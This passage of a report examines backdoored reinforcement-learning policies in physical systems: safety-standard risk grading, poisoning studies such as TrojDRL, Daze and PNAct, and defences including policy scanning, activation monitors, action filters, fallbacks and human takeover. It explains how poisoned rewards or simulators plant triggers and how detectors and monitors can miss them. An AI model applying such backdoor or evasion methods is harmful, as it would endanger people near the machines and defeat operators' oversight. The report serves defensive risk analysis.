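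| People exposed | Few (J) | One or two workers (J) | Occupants and people nearby (J) | 50 million in the 2003 blackout (E) | Staff and neighbours (J) |
| Spread | Services that use the servers (J) | Little (J) | Traffic jams (E) | Very wide (E) | Nearby equipment and people downwind (J) |
| Copies | About 700 shops in one attack (E) | One site's robots (J) | Thousands of cars (J) | One per control room (J) | Few, because plants differ (J) |
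| Reversibility | Days, except for spoiled goods (J) | Some injuries are permanent (J) | Deaths are permanent (J) | Days for power, years for a large transformer (E) | Deaths are permanent, contamination may last years (J) |

The chemical reactor has the least evidence, though most people would put it near the top of the ranking. A paper by ABB, which makes industrial control systems, lists loss of cooling water as a possible cause of the burst column and fire, but this accident is only a prediction.

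The grid dispatcher could harm the most people, but it currently has the least authority. The danger would rise sharply if a control room let the policy carry out its own proposals, even with the same hardware and the same number of customers.

### How one change reverses a ranking

A 1,500 kg car at 72 km/h has 50 times the kinetic energy of a 3,000 kg automated forklift at 7.2 km/h. If the operator limits the car to 5 km/h, its energy falls to about 1,450 joules, roughly a quarter of the forklift's 6,000, and the forklift becomes the more dangerous machine by this measure.

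A crowd can have the same effect. Suppose a toxic release from a remote reactor would seriously injure two of the four people on site, while a car crash on a quiet road might seriously injure one of the two people involved. If the same car drove into a crowd of 40 and injured a tenth of them, four people would be hurt, twice as many as in the release. If the reactor stood beside a housing estate, and a release injured half of the 1,000 people in range, 500 would be hurt.

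These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a label such as "road vehicle" is not enough to estimate severity. The owner also has to know where the machine works and who may be there. An attacker may choose the worst place and time.

### How safety standards grade risk

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research centre, sets out the classes in a study of automated lane centring, steering and braking:

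| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

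Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not the probability of the fault itself. Controllability is the ability of the driver or others to prevent harm by reacting in time.

Together, the classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). If a hazard is at least class 1 on every scale, the standard's table gives the same result as adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

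Suppose a steering fault could kill someone (severity 3) in a common situation (exposure 4). If a driver could normally correct it (controllability 2), the scores total 9 and the hazard is ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability is 3 and the hazard is ASIL D. Volpe used controllability class 3 for all highly automated vehicles because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals.

The exposure class is a poor guide to the danger of a backdoor. A fault that would be fatal and uncontrollable, but only in a very unlikely situation, scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which gives ASIL A, the least strict level. If an attacker can wait for that situation or create it, its low probability is irrelevant. Raising exposure to 4 brings the total to 10, which gives ASIL D, the strictest level.

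IEC 61508 is a more general standard for electronic safety systems and the basis for ISO 26262. It covers safety functions, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with stricter requirements at each level. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the permitted rates of dangerous failure for functions that work continuously or often:

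| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For functions needed less than once a year, the standard instead limits how likely they are to fail when needed. The probability must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1, and the limit tightens with each level to below 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

A higher level makes an accident less frequent but not necessarily milder. In an example from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a plant without protection would have a fatal accident about once in 10 years. A safety function that reduces the risk 80-fold would lower the frequency to about once in 800 years, but the accident would still be fatal.

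### Why failure rates do not describe a trigger

Parts such as relays and sensors wear out at times nobody chooses. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which the failure rate is low and roughly constant for much of a part's life. During that period, the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the hours of use.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles each drive 10 hours a day, and that each has a dangerous random fault once in ten million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3:

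10,000 × 10 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.01 failures per day

The fleet has about one failure every 100 days. If the faults are independent, two on the same day should happen only about once in 55 years, so the manufacturer has time to investigate each crash.

If all the vehicles shared a backdoored policy and a trigger reached 1% of them, 100 would fail at once. Random faults would take more than 27 years to cause that many failures.

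An average failure rate would hide the difference between an attack and random failures. The fleet drives 365 million hours over ten years, so one attack that causes 100 simultaneous failures in that time averages 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. That is within the SIL 2 band and less than three times the random rate.

The calculation depends on the trigger reaching 100 vehicles at once. If the trigger required an attacker's car beside each vehicle, the attacker would need about 100 cars.

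Timing matters even with only one machine. ABB's paper calculates the yearly risk of the column fire when the steam control loop fails:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸

The loop fails about once in ten years. The plant's design, its alarms, and restricted access to the area each reduce the risk tenfold. A relief valve and a separate safety system each reduce it a hundredfold. With all five in place, an accident is expected about once in 100 million years.

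A backdoor in the steam controller could make the loop fail on a day the attacker chooses, so the initial 0.1 becomes 1 and the risk from one attempt is 10⁻⁷. If the attacker waits until people are in the area, restricted access no longer helps and the risk rises to 10⁻⁶. If the relief valve is also out of service, the risk is 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. The yearly figure would be wrong for this attack even if the equipment met its published failure rates.

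Engineers call a failure systematic, rather than random, when it comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance. The IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which more than 60% of the failures were built in before the system entered service. The ILO Encyclopaedia explains that some systematic faults appear only with a particular combination of inputs. A backdoor is also triggered by particular inputs, but an attacker can supply them deliberately.

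Lundteigen notes that the calculated rates do not cover every type of failure, which is one reason the standard also sets requirements for the design process. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. This problem also applies to machine-learning models, which have additional problems of their own.

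An attacker can easily cause some failures that rarely happen by accident. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) gives the example of a car's internal network, which very rarely fails by accident but which an intruder with access can easily block. Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, describes an electrical protection device that malfunctions about once a year. An intruder could make it malfunction again every time someone repaired it, perhaps once a day, while the safety analysis was still based on one malfunction a year.

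Ladkin therefore grades a security risk by the remaining barriers to harm instead of by probability. At the lowest of five levels, nobody knows the weakness exists. At the highest, the means of attack is already installed, and harm depends only on whether someone is willing and able to activate it. A backdoored policy is at the highest level from its first day in service, even if its owner doesn't know about the backdoor.

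The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) says the new text clarifies how the standard applies to AI and security. It requires companies to consider malicious action in the hazard analysis but sets no further requirements of its own for dealing with it. Under a draft published by BSI, the British standards body, protective measures are essential once an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk.

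### Severity without likelihood

One response is to set likelihood aside. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. Freeman and colleagues also assume the attacker understands the equipment and has enough money and tools. The owner then ranks events by the damage they would do.

The objection to ranking risks by severity alone is that it can waste money on disasters that will almost certainly never happen. A €100 million fire with a yearly probability of one in ten million has an expected cost of €10 a year. A €7,000 loss of food with a yearly probability of one in ten has an expected cost of €700 a year. Ranking by severity would put the fire first, even though the food loss costs 70 times as much on average.

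The arithmetic is right if both probabilities are, but failure statistics can't supply the one in ten million for a deliberate attack. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker can study the target, wait for good conditions and even use the defender's own risk analysis to choose a plan.

In one of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. Protecting only against B is best if the attacker chooses the plan more likely to succeed. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, as a dishonest simulator developer could, and switches to A if it won't. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000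 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

Likelihood still matters, and an owner can estimate its limits from the access and effort an attack requires. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a method in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, that rates the effort of an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Poisoning a policy might take an outsider a great deal of effort but its simulator's developer very little, so the owner needs a separate rating for each kind of attacker.

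These ratings do not produce a probability by themselves, because they don't measure whether anyone wants to attack. They can support a rough upper limit, which is sometimes enough for a decision. Suppose an owner judges that the yearly probability of the €100 million fire is at most 1%, so the expected loss is at most €1 million a year. On financial grounds, a safeguard that costs €2 million a year is not worth buying. One that costs €5,000 a year and prevents the fire is worth buying if the probability is above 0.005%. Between those prices, the decision depends more heavily on the probability, which nobody can measure. For such cases, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option with the smallest expected loss under the worst probabilities that the owner cannot rule out.

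Some military safety engineers are even more cautious. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, *MIL-STD-882E* grades software by how severe a failure would be and how much control the software has, because engineers cannot estimate software's reliability as they do for hardware. Slides from a conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, recommend setting the probability of a software failure to 1 when no analysis supports a lower figure. For a backdoor, that means assuming the trigger will appear and assessing what would happen next.

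An upper limit based on access and cost also needs regular revision. It may become too low if a company buys policies from a new supplier or gives an outside contractor access to its training data, or if AI makes attack tools cheaper to write.

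## Safeguards between the controller and the damage

Several safeguards can keep a poisoned policy from causing harm. Its developer may catch the tampering, a buyer may find the backdoor, other equipment may block the harmful command, or a person may take over in time.

### Protecting the training

The first safeguard is to control the training data, to keep the policy from learning a backdoor. A provenance record shows where each batch of data came from and who has handled it since. Burbano and colleagues advise developers to audit their data sources, because false data could come from a tampered recording device in a test vehicle or from an outside supplier. A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a file since the device wrote it, but it can't prove that the device recorded accurate data.

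Developers can also inspect a sample of the data. In the TrojDRL experiments, tampering with 0.025% of the training states was enough. If an inspector checks n records at random, the probability of missing every altered one is

(1 − 0.00025)ⁿ

This is 78% for 1,000 records and 5% for 12,000. Checking 12,000 records is feasible, but the inspector also has to recognise an altered record, and a slightly wrong reward may look ordinary.

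The simulator needs inspection too, because the Daze attack planted a backdoor using only a tampered simulator. A company can compare the simulator's output with recordings from the real machine, but a tampered simulator may behave correctly until the trigger appears. Reading the simulator's source code avoids this problem, if the supplier will release it.

Training on an isolated computer with few authorised users makes it harder for an intruder to change the stored rewards and observations, but it does not protect against poisoned data that the company itself copies onto the computer. A company that buys a finished policy cannot take any of these steps itself and has to ask the supplier for evidence that they were taken.

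### Why learned safety rules are not enough

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to avoid danger as well as to do its job. The policy learns both from the same training process, so an attacker who can alter that process can also alter the safety rule.

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, studied policies that learn from formally written rules. A rule such as "always stay more than 0.5 m from the hazard" becomes a score:

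ρ = the smallest value of (distance to the hazard − 0.5) during the run

The score is the robot's closest approach in meters minus the 0.5 m minimum. A robot that comes no closer than 0.7 m scores 0.2 and has kept the rule, while one that comes within 0.4 m scores −0.1 and has broken it. The training reward comes from such scores, so changing the reward changes what the policy learns to treat as safe.

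The experiments used four simulated tasks from Safety Gym, in which a small robot had to reach a goal, circle inside a boundary, push a box or press the right button without touching hazards. Each attack tampered with 0.5% to 2% of the ten million training steps, and testing then ran for 1,000 episodes per task. In one case with 2% tampering, the robot broke its safety rule in 60% of episodes when the trigger was present. The attacks worked best when the attacker could also change the robot's actions during training. Without the trigger, violations were much rarer, but they became more common as the tampering increased.

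Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing each observation in training with a model's prediction, but this cannot detect an attack that changes only the rewards. Checking the rewards against the sensor data could detect such an attack, though in many tasks rewards are too rare for a mismatch to stand out.

In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full control of training, as a dishonest supplier would have. Three kinds of simulated robot were supposed to reach a goal, avoid eight hazards and keep their average safety cost at or below 25. The table shows the results for one of three safe training methods, at the highest tampering rate in the main experiment.

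| Robot | Reward, no trigger | Safety cost, no trigger | Reward, trigger | Safety cost, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 13.9 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 42.0 |
| Car | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.6 | 46.8 |
| Ant | 26.9 | 17.6 | 41.6 | 37.3 |

The trigger raised the reward as well as the cost, because a robot that ignores hazards can reach its goal more directly. A monitor that tracked only reward would record an improvement.

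The team called a backdoor effective if the trigger raised the average cost above both its normal level and the limit, and stealthy if the trigger did not lower the reward and the cost stayed within the limit without the trigger. The backdoors met both standards in 40 of the 45 combinations of robot, training method and amount of tampering. But costs varied widely between episodes, so a policy that met the limit on average still exceeded it in some ordinary episodes.

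The compromised policies could look safer than clean ones. Without the trigger, they met the cost limit in 44 of the 45 combinations, while only five of the nine clean safe policies met it. A buyer who compared safety records might therefore have chosen a compromised policy. The team suggests that the compromised policies did better because the attack explicitly trains them to avoid unsafe actions whenever the trigger is absent. The trigger by itself did not make the task much more dangerous, since it changed the clean policies' average costs by no more than about 3.

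### Limits that hold despite tampering

A designer can instead choose a controller whose safety limit holds even if some of the data is false. Burbano and colleagues developed two such defences for the conventional controllers in their BADControl experiments.

The simpler one, regularisation, penalises large values in the calculation that sets the controller's parameters. For PID controllers built from poisoned data, it reduced the peak gain from 1.5 to 1.1 in cruise control and from 2.5 to 1.5 in lane keeping. It also removed the amplification from the LQR lane-keeping controller, but the LQR cruise controller's peak gain stayed at 5.2. For LQR, the penalty applies to an intermediate step of the calculation, so the final controller can still amplify a disturbance sharply.

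The other defence, robust optimisation, limits the peak gain directly. If D is the recorded data, K the controller and Δ a possible change to the data, the designer solves this problem:

minimise L(K), subject to peak gain(K, D + Δ) < γ for every Δ with no entry larger than ε

L(K) measures how badly the controller does its normal job, and γ is the highest gain that the designer will accept. If the attacker changed no entry by more than ε, the possibilities covered include the true data, so the limit holds for that data too. There are infinitely many possible changes, but a single matrix condition can provably replace them all, and standard software can solve the resulting problem. In several simulations with this defence, the attacker could not cause a crash.

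The extra condition can reduce normal performance. It leaves fewer controllers to choose from, so the best of them can be no better than the best available without it. A stricter γ or a larger ε narrows the choice further and may leave no controller at all. The team did not quantify the loss, but in the cruise-control example the protected controller's response stayed very close to that of the clean one, which suggests that the loss there was small.

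The guarantee depends on guessing ε correctly, and it applies to LQR controllers and a linear model of the vehicle, not to neural-network policies.

### Searching a finished policy

A buyer who cannot inspect the training can still examine the policy. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for backdoors in agents that play two-player games, where the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent. It trained a second agent to play against the suspect and rewarded that agent when the suspect did badly. After a few moves, the second agent stopped acting. A healthy agent should do well against a motionless opponent, so poor play at that point is a sign of a backdoor.

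The team tested 50 compromised and 50 clean agents for each game and type of agent. The method classified every agent correctly when it used several randomised starting conditions, but with only one, its accuracy fell to about 80% in three of the four games. The moves it found activated the backdoor even when they did not match the real trigger, which probably made the search easier. A backdoor with a more precise trigger could be harder to find.

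*Plan2Cleanse* searches for backdoor triggers by planning through possible sequences of moves in a simulator, without access to the policy's internal parameters. It detected more than 99% of backdoors in games between simulated humanoids. It can also check for the triggers it has found during play and replan the agent's response, which raised the win rate from 35% to 53%.

Both methods search for behaviour that lowers the agent's reward. The compromised robots in the PNAct experiments earned more reward when triggered, so finding their backdoors would also require searching for behaviour that raises the safety cost.

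Another approach is to monitor the neurons inside the neural network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, recorded how strongly individual neurons responded while an agent crossed a simulated grid containing lava. They used 10,000 episodes without the backdoor trigger to learn the normal activation ranges of 64 neurons. Their detector raised an alarm if too many neurons left their normal ranges.

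The best version detected 92% of the triggered episodes and gave false alarms in 3% of normal ones. The team found it by comparing nine detectors at 80 alarm levels, using episodes with a known trigger. A real defender could measure the false-alarm rate on clean episodes but would have no triggered episodes to measure the detection rate on.

### Correcting what the policy sees and does

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and correct its observations or actions while it runs. One method projects each observation onto the patterns seen in clean operation. Suppose two neighbouring temperature sensors in a server room always rise and fall together by the same amount. If one suddenly reads 3 degrees above normal and the other 1 degree below, the projection replaces both readings with the nearest pair that fits the pattern, which is 1 degree above normal for each. This would remove a trigger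 that depended on the difference between the sensors, but it would also remove evidence of a real hot spot next to one of them.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, check the policy's actions instead. At each step, they compare the probability p of every possible action with its mean μ and standard deviation σ in clean operation:

drift score = ½ × the sum of ((p − μ)/σ)² over all actions

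If an action normally has a probability of 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a jump to 60% adds 50 to the score. After five high scores in a row, the program replaces the policy's action with one typical of clean runs half the time.

The team compared this with the projection method on compromised agents in Atari games. The table shows average scores.

| Game and condition | No defence | Projection | BehaviorGuard |
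|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, no trigger | 445 | 212 | 465 |
| Breakout, trigger | 33 | 221 | 518 |
| Space Invaders, no trigger | 722 | 282 | 775 |
| Space Invaders, trigger | 114 | 429 | 783 |
| Seaquest, no trigger | 1,663 | 902 | 1,673 |
| Seaquest, trigger | 141 | 825 | 1,656 |

Projection helped when the trigger was present but cut the score by 46% to 61% when it was absent. That loss may depend partly on how the defender sets up projection. Vyas and colleagues found that projection with 32,768 clean samples could neutralise a simple trigger in Breakout and keep the agent's performance, but it took several days to run, longer than training the agent had taken.

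BehaviorGuard did much better in these games, but its correction would be hard to use on a road. The replacement action depends on how much time has passed, not on what is in front of the agent. This can work in a game that starts in much the same way each time, but in a car, a command that was typical 40 seconds into an earlier journey could cause a crash. The wait for five high scores would also vary, from 0.05 seconds in a car that receives a command every 10 milliseconds to 25 minutes in a server room that receives one every five minutes. Yu and colleagues note that the method may need recalibration when conditions change, and they have not yet tested it against attackers who try to avoid it.

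A third approach is to replace a suspicious observation with a prediction. In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the next state of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from its last state and action. If the observation differed too much from the prediction, the policy received the prediction instead. In one test, a trigger that kept reappearing for two steps at a time reduced the robot's score from 2,994 to 64, and the defence raised it to 3,085. A simpler model, trained only to predict the state accurately, raised it to only 679, because small errors in the predicted state led the policy to choose quite different actions.

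The defence needs clean data and an accurate model, and the test covered only brief triggers. If a trigger lasted several seconds, the robot would have to act on one prediction after another, and the errors could accumulate. A real but unexpected event may also look like tampering. If a child runs into the road, the correct observation differs sharply from the prediction, and replacing it with the prediction would hide the child from the policy.

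Later work has defeated some of these defences, so passing one of them does not prove that a policy is safe.

### Leaving enough room to stop

A safety layer can prevent a crash without detecting the backdoor. One kind, a filter, checks each command before the machine carries it out:

allow the command only if the next state is in R

Here R is the set of states from which a trusted backup controller can still bring the system to a safe state without passing through an unsafe one.

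For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe state is a standstill. At speed v, with braking b and a delay τ before the brakes act, the vehicle needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2b)

A machine moving at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. A half-second delay adds 5 m, for a total of 15 m.

Suppose the obstacle is 16 m away and the filter checks a command every tenth of a second. If the policy holds its speed, the vehicle will be 15 m away at the next check, which is just enough room to stop, so the filter allows the command. If the policy accelerates at 2 m/s², the vehicle will be 14.99 m away but will need 15.5 m to stop, so the filter blocks the command. At the next check, holding the speed would also leave too little room, so the backup controller starts to brake. The vehicle stops in time even if the policy commands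 acceleration throughout. The filter would also block a clean policy that made the same mistake.

This result depends on accurate sensors. If a sensor overstates the distance by 5 m, braking begins when only 10 m remain. The vehicle uses 5 m of that during the delay and hits the obstacle at

√(10² − 2 × 5 × 5) ≈ 7.1 m/s

A wrong model can be just as dangerous. If the road is wet and the brakes can achieve only 2.5 m/s², the 15 m that the filter leaves is again too short, and the impact speed is also 7.1 m/s. A designer could make the filter always assume a wet road, but it would then calculate a stopping distance of 25 m, and the vehicle would have to slow down much earlier on dry roads.

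A filter also prevents only the harms its designers specified. One that checks stopping distance would not keep a vehicle from braking needlessly and starting a traffic jam, or a robot arm from dropping a heavy part.

### Fallbacks, limits and shutdown

When a filter blocks a command, something else has to control the machine. This fallback controller should be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly and should not come from the same training as the policy. The PID loops that used to cool the Chinese server rooms meet both conditions. The fallback must also take over while it can still recover the system. For the laboratory helicopter in the earlier restart study, that window was at most 1.23 seconds.

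Hard limits make it easier for the fallback to prevent damage. If the vehicle in the example could not exceed 5 m/s, it would need only 5 m to stop instead of 15 m. The limit has to be somewhere the policy cannot change it, such as in the motor's electronics. A mechanical relief valve needs no sensor or software, because the pressure itself pushes it open. But the valve protects only against pressure above its setting, and it needs somewhere safe to release the contents.

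An independent shutdown system has its own sensors, its own computer and its own means of stopping the process. Suppose that it fails 1% of the time when needed. If it shared a sensor with the policy, and an attacker had a 5% chance of falsifying that sensor, its probability of failure would be about

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

One shared part would make the protection six times as likely to fail. Attackers can also target a separate safety system, as they did in the Triton attack in Saudi Arabia. The failure rates in the safety standards do not cover such attacks.

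All these layers depend on the system having a safe state. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, and many chemical processes can shut down safely if engineers have planned for it. In other systems, stopping itself causes harm. A data centre overheats if its cooling stops, and disconnecting a grid's power lines causes a blackout.

An aircraft in flight has no safe state nearby, because it has to keep flying until it lands. If the nearest suitable runway is an hour away, the fallback has to control the aircraft for an hour and then land it, possibly in bad weather. A filter for an aircraft would have to check whether the fallback could still reach a runway and land, which requires a much more complicated model than calculating a stopping distance does. If the fallback relied on false airspeed or altitude readings, it could lose control of a mechanically sound aircraft.

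### Human takeover

The last safeguard is a human operator. Vyas and colleagues suggest that their detector could hand over control of a car when it finds something abnormal. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the operator would get about 300 false alarms for each real one if one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, and might respond slowly to the real one.

A vehicle keeps moving before even a prompt response takes effect. The table compares the stopping distances for an automatic brake with a half-second delay, a driver with the average reaction time of 2.5 seconds used in the driver-assistance studies, and a distracted driver with an assumed reaction time of 8 seconds. The vehicle decelerates at 5 m/s² in each case.

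| Who brakes | Delay | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Distance needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.5 seconds | 15 m | 105 m |
| Attentive driver | 2.5 seconds | 35 m | 165 m |
| Distracted driver | 8 seconds | 90 m | 330 m |

Some attentive drivers take longer than the average, so a design that allows exactly 2.5 seconds would fail for many of them. A driver is also more likely to be distracted after the policy has driven well for months.

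People have more time to intervene in slower systems. The cold store in the earlier example took 2.6 hours to become too warm after its cooling stopped. If an alarm went off at once and a technician arrived an hour later, 1.6 hours would remain for restoring the cooling. The alarm would need its own thermometer, and the technician would need a switch that bypasses the policy. An operator in a remote control room would be in a weaker position than a driver, who can look at the road, because the operator sees only the sensor readings.

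A shared backdoor could also overwhelm the people on duty. Suppose 100 driverless vehicles fail at once and five remote operators each need two minutes to take over and park a vehicle. The last vehicles would not be parked for 40 minutes, so every vehicle needs a way to stop safely before an operator takes over.
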